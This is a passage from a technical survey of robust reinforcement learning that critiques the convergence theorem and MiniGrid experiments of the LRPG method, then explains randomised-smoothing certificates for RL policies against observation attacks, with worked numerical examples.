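Each set can be larger than the one before it. If a sensor may misreport a robot's position within a room but never reports the wrong room, a policy that chooses a different action for each room is a fixed point but not constant. A policy that alternates between two equally good actions can have zero noise disadvantage without being a fixed point. A policy can also have zero regret without having zero disadvantage in every state, because gains from misreadings in some states may cancel losses in others. The constant policies and the fixed points form convex sets, but the two larger sets may not be convex, which makes them harder to search.

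The largest set also includes policies that earn more with noise than without it. In the two-state example, a policy that always picks the wrong action earns 0. If noise swaps 10 per cent of observations, the policy earns 0.1, so its regret is −0.1 and it counts as maximally robust.

This also contradicts the paper's corollary that for some reward function only the fixed points are maximally robust. The proof uses a different reward function for each policy it must exclude, but the corollary requires a single function that excludes them all. In a one-step problem, no such function exists unless every policy is a fixed point. Regret in such a problem is linear in the action probabilities and zero for the uniform policy, so if moving away from that policy in one direction makes regret positive, moving in the opposite direction makes it negative.

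### Training noise for an unknown disturbance

The designer usually does not know the real kernel $T$, so LRPG uses a training kernel $\tilde T$, chosen so that its only fixed points are the constant policies. Constant policies are fixed points of every kernel, so moving a policy towards the fixed points of $\tilde T$ also moves it towards fixed points of $T$.

A finite kernel has this property if repeated misreadings can lead from any state to any other. For each action, a fixed point has a state where that action's probability is highest. This probability is an average of the action's probabilities in the states that the noise may report, so all of those states must share the highest value. The same holds for the states that the noise may report from there, and eventually for every state. Small uniform or Gaussian errors are enough, because repeated errors can add up to any distance.

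The corresponding guarantee is weak. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a policy within total variation distance $a$ of a constant policy is also within $a$ of a fixed point of any other kernel. But a useful policy is rarely close to constant. A deterministic policy that uses three actions is at distance at least 2/3 from every constant policy in some state. A small $a$ does limit the regret, since $\pi$ and $\pi_T$ then differ by at most $2a$ in each state. The argument behind the corrected SA-Reg bound then gives $\rho\le4ar_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is $40{,}000\,ar_{\max}$ for $\gamma=0.99$.

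The case for local noise is more practical. Local noise compares each state mostly with its neighbours, so a policy that changes its action in only a few places scores well even if it is far from constant. This favours smooth policies, but it may also remove differences in action between states that the real noise would never confuse, such as states in two different rooms.

### The update rule and its theorem

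The quantity that LRPG tries to reduce is the average squared change in action probabilities under the training noise:

$$F(\theta)=\frac12\sum_s\bar d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_{\tilde T}(a|s)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar d^\pi(s)$ is the long-run share of time that the policy spends in $s$. SA-Reg, by contrast, penalises the worst nearby observation. Suppose a deterministic policy would change its action at 1 per cent of the noisy readings of some state. That state adds 0.0001 to the average in $F$, whereas its total variation distance for SA-Reg is 1. LRPG can thus neglect observations that rarely occur by chance but that an attacker would choose.

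At each step the algorithm samples one noisy observation $y$ for the current state and moves the policy at $s$ towards the policy at $y$. The full update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+(\beta_1+\lambda\beta_2)\nabla J+\beta_2\,g,\qquad g=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi(a|y)\big)\nabla\pi(a|s)\Big],$$

with the same rule for $\lambda$ as before. The agent acts on true observations throughout, so the method needs no interval bounds, second learner or runs under noise. Any policy gradient algorithm can supply $\nabla J$.

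Theorem 6 of the paper applies when every policy can get from any state to any other and the base algorithm converges to locally or globally optimal parameters $\theta^*$. Under these conditions, LRPG converges with probability 1 to parameters that minimise $F$ while keeping the return within $\varepsilon$ of $J(\theta^*)$. If $\theta^*$ is only a local optimum, the result applies only in a neighbourhood of $\theta^*$.

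The proof is sound in the tabular case for the robustness step alone, but difficulties arise when that step is combined with the return objective. Each robustness update replaces the action probabilities at a state with a weighted average of those probabilities and the ones at a noisy observation of the state. Averaging never increases the largest difference between two policies, and the sampling error has mean zero, so a standard theorem on stochastic approximation shows that the policy converges to a fixed point.

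### Problems with the theorem

The tolerance is relative to $J(\theta^*)$, not to $J^*$. The actual sub-optimality gap can therefore be as large as

$$\big(J^*-J(\theta^*)\big)+\varepsilon.$$

The first term is zero for tabular policies with good coverage of the starting states, but nothing bounds it for PPO with ordinary neural networks. In the chain of 602 states from the first section, training that stalls at the start leaves a gap of at least 75, before counting any return lost to robustness.

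The learning rates cause a more serious problem. The proof relies on the conditions of Skalse and colleagues, which require $\beta_2/\beta_1$ to approach zero. Because the update always includes $\beta_1\nabla J$, this term eventually outweighs the robustness step wherever the gradient of the return is clearly nonzero. Robustness then affects only the choice between policies with equal returns. This is correct if the tolerance shrinks to zero, but not if it is fixed.

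In the two-state example, where the nominal return is $0.6+0.4p$, the least fragile policy within a tolerance of 0.1 picks the matching action with probability $p=0.75$. But the return increases with $p$, so the update with these step sizes drives $p$ to 1 and leaves the tolerance unused. The same happens with $\varepsilon=0.5$, which would allow the constant policy of always playing safe. A remark after the theorem limits the theorem's claim to cases where $F$ has a minimum within the tolerance, but a constant policy is such a minimum, so the remark does not exclude this case.

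If the step sizes keep a fixed ratio instead, the result depends on that ratio. With training noise that swaps 10 per cent of observations, the policy settles at $p=0.75$ if $\beta_1$ is at most about $0.19\beta_2$, and at $p=1$ if $\beta_1$ is at least $0.25\beta_2$. A simple fix would be to drop the separate $\beta_1$ term once the return has converged, so that only the multiplier protects the return.

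The proof also repeats the claim that linear combinations of invex functions are invex. The argument that saves the result for ranked returns fails here, because $F$ compares action probabilities at different observations and is not a return for any fixed reward. LRPG therefore also fails the condition that all objectives have the same form. As a result, bad local optima like those in the left–right example are possible when the robustness step is large. A shrinking $\beta_2/\beta_1$ would remove this problem for a tabular policy, but only by making the robustness step negligible.

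$g$ is also not the true gradient of $F$. It holds the policy at $y$ fixed, although the same update may change it, and leaves out the policy's effect on which states the agent visits. This can change the answer even if the multiplier works perfectly. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the right action earns 2 in the first and 1 in the second, while the wrong action earns nothing. Under the training noise, the agent misreads the first state 30 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. The highest return is 1.5, and the tolerance is 0.1.

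$F$ depends only on the distance between the action probabilities at the two observations. Reducing this distance lowers the return least if the policy makes its mistakes in the second state, where they reduce the return half as much. Taking the wrong action there 20 per cent of the time uses the whole tolerance and reduces the distance from 1 to 0.8. LRPG's direction, however, weights each state by how often the noise causes it to be misread. The first state's weight is three times as large, while mistakes there reduce the return only twice as much, so LRPG's policy takes the wrong action in the first state 10 per cent of the time. Both policies have a return of 1.4, but LRPG's has a distance of 0.9, and its $F$ is 27 per cent above the minimum. Its robustness regret under the training noise is 0.315 instead of 0.28.

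Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that $g$ is not the true gradient, but argue that in a table the two always point in broadly the same direction because the robustness step converges on its own. Convergence does not imply this. In one counterexample, four states occur equally often whatever the agent does, and the policy picks the first of two actions with probabilities 0.91, 0.93, 0.09 and 0.07 in states 1 to 4. The noise always reports state 2 as state 1 and state 4 as state 3. It reports states 1 and 3 correctly 90 per cent of the time, as each other 5 per cent of the time, and as states 2 and 4 respectively the other 5 per cent. Moving each probability a tenth of the way to its noisy average raises $F$ by about 2 per cent. Repeated steps eventually reduce $F$ to zero, but with a constraint on the return they need not end at the constrained minimum.

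The limit on the loss of return does not depend on these arguments about robustness. A designer can run the finished policy without noise and check whether its return is within $\varepsilon$ of what the base algorithm achieved. This check does not show that training found the least fragile policy.

### Low regret and high return under noise

Even the correct solution of the lexicographic problem may do worse under noise than the policy it replaces. The return under noise falls short of $J^*$ by the lost nominal return plus the regret, so a policy within the tolerance is guaranteed only $J^*-\varepsilon-\rho(\pi,T)$. Solving the problem reduces fragility, but it may lower nominal return by the full tolerance while reducing regret by much less.

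The two-state example shows this for the solution with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The table gives the return when noise swaps a given share of observations, with the robustness regret in brackets.

| Share swapped | Ordinary optimum, $p=1$ | Lexicographic solution, $p=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 (0) | 0.900 (0) |
| 10% | 0.900 (0.100) | 0.825 (0.075) |
| 40% | 0.600 (0.400) | 0.600 (0.300) |
| 50% | 0.500 (0.500) | 0.525 (0.375) |
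| 100% | 0.000 (1.000) | 0.150 (0.750) |

At a noise level of 10 per cent, regret falls from 0.1 to 0.075, but return under noise also falls, from 0.9 to 0.825, because nominal return drops by 0.1 and regret by only 0.025. The change increases return under noise only if noise swaps more than 40 per cent of observations.

If the designer knows the noise, the return under noise, $J(\pi_T)$, is a better second objective. The ordinary optimum always meets the tolerance, so the policy that maximises $J(\pi_T)$ within the tolerance does at least as well under that noise. In the example, this objective would keep $p=1$ at 10 per cent noise. If the noise is unknown, the designer cannot use this objective, and lowering $F$ works more like insurance. In the example, it reduces the return by 0.075 under mild noise and raises it by 0.15 under a full swap.

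### Tests in MiniGrid

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested LRPG in the same three MiniGrid grid worlds as PPO and SA-Reg. In these worlds, a single wrong step can end a run. They allowed a loss of 1 per cent of the estimated return and again reported the median of ten agents. LR-PPO is LRPG built on PPO, and the table shows versions trained with uniform and with Gaussian noise.

| World and disturbance | PPO | LR-PPO, uniform | LR-PPO, Gaussian | PPO with SA-Reg |
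|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap, none | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LavaGap, uniform | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LavaGap, Gaussian | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| LavaGap, attack | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| LavaCrossing, none | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LavaCrossing, uniform | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| LavaCrossing, Gaussian | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| LavaCrossing, attack | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
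| DynamicObstacles, none | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| DynamicObstacles, uniform | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| DynamicObstacles, Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| DynamicObstacles, attack | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Here LRPG lowers regret by much more than it lowers nominal return. In LavaCrossing under uniform noise, regret falls from 0.45 with PPO to 0.01 with LR-PPO trained on uniform noise, while the undisturbed score falls by only 0.02. That drop in score is about 2 per cent, slightly more than the tolerance. However, the spread between runs is large enough to explain it, and the tolerance applies to the agent's own estimate, not to a comparison with a separately trained PPO agent.

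In all three worlds, both versions of LR-PPO scored higher than SA-Reg under random noise but lower under attack. This fits their training objectives, since LR-PPO uses an average over noisy observations and SA-Reg uses a maximum over permitted ones. Training with uniform noise gave results equal to or better than training with Gaussian noise, even when the test used Gaussian noise, and in LavaGap it raised the score under attack from 0.21 to 0.71. Both noise kernels have only constant policies as fixed points, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

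Results with A2C were less convincing. In LavaCrossing, uniform training noise raised the score under uniform noise from 0.66 to 0.78, but under attack the score was 0.04, compared with 0.06 for plain A2C. In DynamicObstacles it lowered the undisturbed score from 0.91 to 0.88. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried reducing the noise disadvantage directly, so that the policy could still react to noise where this did no harm. In DynamicObstacles this kept the undisturbed score at 0.91 and raised the score under uniform noise from 0.27 to 0.56, compared with 0.43 when reducing $F$ with uniform training noise. They did not prove convergence for this variant.

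The experiments do not show how much the ranking contributes. They do not compare the method with the same penalty at a fixed weight, which would show whether the multiplier helps, or with an agent trained directly on noisy observations. Half of the random-noise tests use the same noise as training. The theorem's conditions are not known to hold in these experiments, because the agents use neural networks and, in two of the three worlds, see only part of the grid. Jarne Ornia and colleagues expect that methods with a model of the environment, which can filter out noise, may do better where guarantees are not needed.

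### Regret bounds for ranked rewards

Later theoretical work studies how quickly an agent can learn ranked objectives. It measures ordinary regret, the reward lost during learning compared with always acting optimally, which is unrelated to robustness regret. It starts with the multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and several actions of unknown average reward. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (Hüyük and Tekin, 2019) defines a separate regret for each objective. If the learner knows the best achievable averages in advance, exactly or approximately, its total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long it learns. Without this knowledge, the regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

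Ranked rewards can make learning easier. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) gives an algorithm that uses all the objectives together to rule out actions. This helps because an action that is hard to distinguish from the best one on the first objective may be clearly worse on another. Under the paper's assumptions about how the objectives relate, the algorithm beats the lower bounds that apply to learning from the first objective alone.

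*Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* extends regret bounds to multi-step problems and claims the first such bounds for any multi-objective reinforcement learning algorithm. All three works rank rewards that the agent can observe. LRPG's second objective depends on how the policy would act on observations the agent has not received, so these bounds do not apply to it.

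## Certificates for smoothed policies

The convergence guarantees in earlier sections depend on the training algorithm, and most do not cover neural networks. Another approach is to prove a lower bound on the trained policy's return under attack, without changing how it is trained. One way to obtain such a bound is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to everything the policy observes.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) applies this idea to whole runs. At every step, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate of its observation and then acts as usual. The smoothed policy is the disturbed policy $\pi_T$ from the first section, with a Gaussian kernel $T$ that the designer chooses. Smoothing therefore lowers nominal return by exactly the robustness regret $\rho(\pi,T)$, but it also masks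 small alterations, because if an attacker shifts an observation by much less than $\sigma$, the policy receives almost the same distribution of inputs as before.

### From noisy runs to a guaranteed return

The certificate limits the attacker's total budget $b_{\text{tot}}$, the Euclidean length of all the changes to observations in a run, taken together. The attacker may spread this budget evenly or use it all on one crucial step. Moving every observation by $b$ in a run of $H$ steps uses $b\sqrt H$ of the budget.

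Suppose that without an attack the smoothed policy achieves some outcome, such as a return of at least 50, with probability at least $p$. Kumar, Levine and Feizi prove that under any attack within the budget, the probability is still at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{b_{\text{tot}}}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

The formula is easiest to see with one step and a one-number observation, where the outcome occurs for some set of noise values with total probability $p$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, the attacker can do the most damage when this set is all values below the threshold $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Shifting the observation upwards by $b_{\text{tot}}$ then lowers the outcome's probability to the value in the formula.

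The usual proof for image classifiers requires the noisy input to follow a shifted Gaussian distribution. This fails in runs with many steps, because the agent's actions may reveal information about the sampled noise, which the attacker can use to choose later alterations. Kumar and colleagues show that the worst case is the same as if the attacker used the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation. Their theorem makes no assumptions about the policy, so it covers neural networks, and it does not require the environment to be an MDP.

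To certify the average return, the designer runs the smoothed policy without an attack, estimates the probability of reaching each possible return, and applies the formula to these probabilities. With 10,000 runs, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that every estimate is within 0.0136 of the true probability.

Suppose the smoothed policy earns 100 in 80 per cent of these runs, 50 in 15 per cent and nothing in the other 5 per cent, an average of 87.5. Subtracting 0.0136 from each probability gives 0.936 for earning at least 50 and 0.786 for earning 100. An attack can lower both probabilities further, and the certified average is 50 times the sum of what remains.

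| Attacker's budget | Return of at least 50 | Return of 100 | Certified average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.936 | 0.786 | 86.1 |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.847 | 0.616 | 73.2 |
| $\sigma$ | 0.700 | 0.418 | 55.9 |
| $2\sigma$ | 0.318 | 0.114 | 21.6 |

Kumar and colleagues call the bound on each probability tight because a one-step game attains it. For most policies, the true worst case may be much better than the bound implies.

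### The sub-optimality gap of a certified policy

A certified return limits the sub-optimality gap only if the designer knows $J^*$ or an upper bound on it. If no policy in the example can earn more than 100, the first row limits the smoothed policy's nominal gap to 13.9, and the third row limits its shortfall from $J^*$ under attack to 44.1. Kumar and colleagues certify the undiscounted reward of a finite run, so their figures are not directly comparable with a discounted $J^*$.

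The guarantee applies only to the smoothed policy, so the agent must keep adding noise in operation. It also assumes that the sampled runs come from the environment where the agent will work, so it does not cover simulator errors.

The confidence level accounts only for chance in the sampled runs. At 95 per cent, at most one certificate in twenty is too high because of that chance, and a valid certificate covers every attack within the budget. A designer who certifies many policies and keeps the one with the highest certificate needs fresh runs or a stricter confidence level, because the highest certificate is more likely to be too high by chance.

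### Certificates on single actions

A certificate can guarantee that bounded changes to the observation will not change the agent's action in a given state. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) uses interval bounds to certify this for changes of one intensity level per pixel in Atari games. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses smoothing to certify both single actions and total reward.

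For single actions, they average a Q-network's output over many noisy copies of the observation and choose the action with the highest average. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the network's lowest possible output is 0 and its highest is 1. The action stays the same if the attacker moves the observation by less than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big).$$

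In a deterministic environment, if this radius exceeds $b$ at every step, the attacker cannot change the run. But a single state with a small radius breaks the guarantee, even if the action there hardly matters. Wu and colleagues therefore compute which actions an attacker could cause in each state and follow every resulting run through a search tree. The lowest return in the tree is a lower bound on the return under attack. The method works only in deterministic environments, and the number of branches can grow very quickly.

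Their other two certificates concern the total reward of a policy that uses one noise draw per step, as in policy smoothing. One bounds the average return under attack by subtracting a fixed multiple of $b\sqrt H/\sigma$ from the average return without an attack. In the example above, with $b\sqrt H=\sigma$, it certifies an average of only 7.7, even without allowing for sampling error. The other bounds a percentile of the return and is much tighter. Under the same attack, the median return is at least the 15.9th percentile of returns without an attack, which is 50 in the example. Wu and colleagues define the attack as a fixed sequence of alterations, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same percentile formula for an attacker who reacts to events during the run.

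The radius for single actions depends on the range of the network's outputs, which Wu and colleagues estimate from sampled states. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) argues that too narrow an estimate overstates robustness. In its example, with averages of 3 and −3, $\sigma=0.1$ and 100 noise samples, the radius is 0.007 if outputs range from −10 to 10, but 0.086 if they range from −3.5 to 3.5. This criticism applies to an agent that acts on unclipped outputs. Wu and colleagues clip the outputs to the estimated range before averaging, which makes the radius valid for the clipped policy.

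Sun, Gao and Weng avoid the estimate by using the share of noisy copies for which each action is best. These shares always lie between 0 and 1, so they can replace $q_1$ and $q_2$ directly.

### How much noise to add

Solving the probability formula for the budget gives the largest attack that leaves the probability of success at $\xi$ or more:

$$b_{\text{tot}}=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\xi)\big).$$

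Doubling the noise would double this radius if $p$ stayed the same, but more noise also makes the agent's observations less accurate, which lowers $p$ and the nominal return.

A simple task shows how the noise and the adversary's budget affect return. An object is at −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 for naming the correct side. It names the side that matches the sign of its observed position. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to the observation, its nominal return is $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Its certified return against an adversary with total perturbation budget $b_{\text{tot}}$ is $\Phi((1-b_{\text{tot}})/\sigma)$.

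| Noise $\sigma$ | Nominal return | Certified, budget 0.5 | Certified, budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

More noise raises the certified return only for the larger budget, and even then the agent would do better by always naming the same side, which earns 0.5. For the smaller budget, no noise is best, because an attacker who can move the observation by only 0.5 never changes its sign. Smoothing is useful when the policy is a large network and nobody can work out how large a perturbation would change its decisions, because the certificate on total reward requires only noisy runs.

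Wu and colleagues found similar differences between games when they certified agents from nine training methods. In Freeway, agents tolerated a lot of noise. More noise steadily improved the certificates of agents trained with SA-Reg or RADIAL, but barely changed those of ordinary agents. In Pong, most methods needed noise with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.03, and the tree search certified a non-zero return only when both the attack and the noise were small.

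### Short games and long games

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on Cartpole, Mountain Car, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one goal. In Cartpole and one-goal Pong, the average score certified for the smoothed agent was higher than the average score of an undefended agent under an actual attack. The undefended agent is a weak baseline, but the comparison shows that the certificates were informative.

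The certificate was uninformative for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 goals. Kumar and colleagues explain that, under the bound, an early disturbance can affect all later rewards, even though one rally in Pong has little influence on the next.

Sampling error may be another cause. Suppose an agent plays 25 independent rounds and wins each with probability 0.9, while an attacker can apply a perturbation of up to $0.5\sigma$ per round, or $2.5\sigma$ in total. If the designer knew the distribution of wins exactly, the theorem would certify an average of 18.1 wins. With estimates from 10,000 runs, it certifies only 7.6, because the sampling correction caps every probability at 0.986 and the formula then reduces that cap to 0.39. More runs would recover part of the difference.

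*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends certificates on average reward to other measures of the attack's size and to attacks on actions.

### Training policies to tolerate the noise

Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with noise, but smoothing can greatly reduce the return of a policy that has not learned to cope with noise. Sun and colleagues measured this effect on three Atari games. Their method, S-DQN, places a denoising network in front of a trained Q-network and trains the denoiser to recover the original observation and action values. The table gives normalised scores, with attacks limited by the largest change to any pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

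| Agent | No attack | Attack of 0.01 | Attack of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| RADIAL | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.210 |
| RADIAL, smoothed after training | 0.310 | 0.295 | 0.240 |
| S-DQN with an ordinary Q-network | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.377 |
| S-DQN with a RADIAL Q-network | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.735 |

Smoothing RADIAL after training cut its nominal score by two thirds and helped only slightly against the larger attack. The denoiser prevented nearly all of this loss.

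Sun and colleagues also found that standard attacks make smoothed agents look more robust than they are. A gradient attack that ignored the smoothing noise lowered S-DQN's Freeway score only from 34.0 to 32.0, but one that included the noise lowered it to 6.6. In RoadRunner, the score fell from 47,480 to 17,740 under the first attack and to 0 under the second.

For continuous actions, S-PPO uses the median action over noisy observations, in both training and operation. Even a small attack can change this action, but the change is bounded. If the attacker moves the observation by $\sigma/2$, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the actions without an attack. On two simulated robots, smoothing PPO after training reduced its normalised nominal score from 0.870 to 0.783, while training with smoothing raised it to 0.929.

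In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train a Q-network for a larger certified radius. Their loss widens the gap between the two highest action values under noise. Because this interferes with learning accurate values, a second network learns them in the ordinary way and the first imitates its choice of actions. The loss is a proxy for the certified radius, and training is not guaranteed to increase that radius. But the final certificate is valid either way, because it comes from policy smoothing after training.

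CAMP certified higher average returns than training with Gaussian noise alone. The largest gain was at $\sigma=0.4$ in a version of Cartpole where the agent sees five frames. CAMP doubled the certified return there for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. Training with CAMP took about twice as long in most environments. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested agents without noise, CAMP scored 195.8 in this version of Cartpole and the baseline scored 199.5. CAMP matched or slightly exceeded the baseline in the other three environments they report. These scores do not measure how much smoothing lowers return, but Wang and colleagues note that a smoothed agent's certified return is well below what the same agent earns without noise.

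The gains on Atari games were smaller and applied to very weak attacks. In one-goal Pong, they were clearest for total budgets between 0.04 and 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel of a single 84-by-84 frame by 1/255 uses 0.33, which is more than the largest of these budgets. The Atari attacks in earlier sections could make a change of that size at every step.
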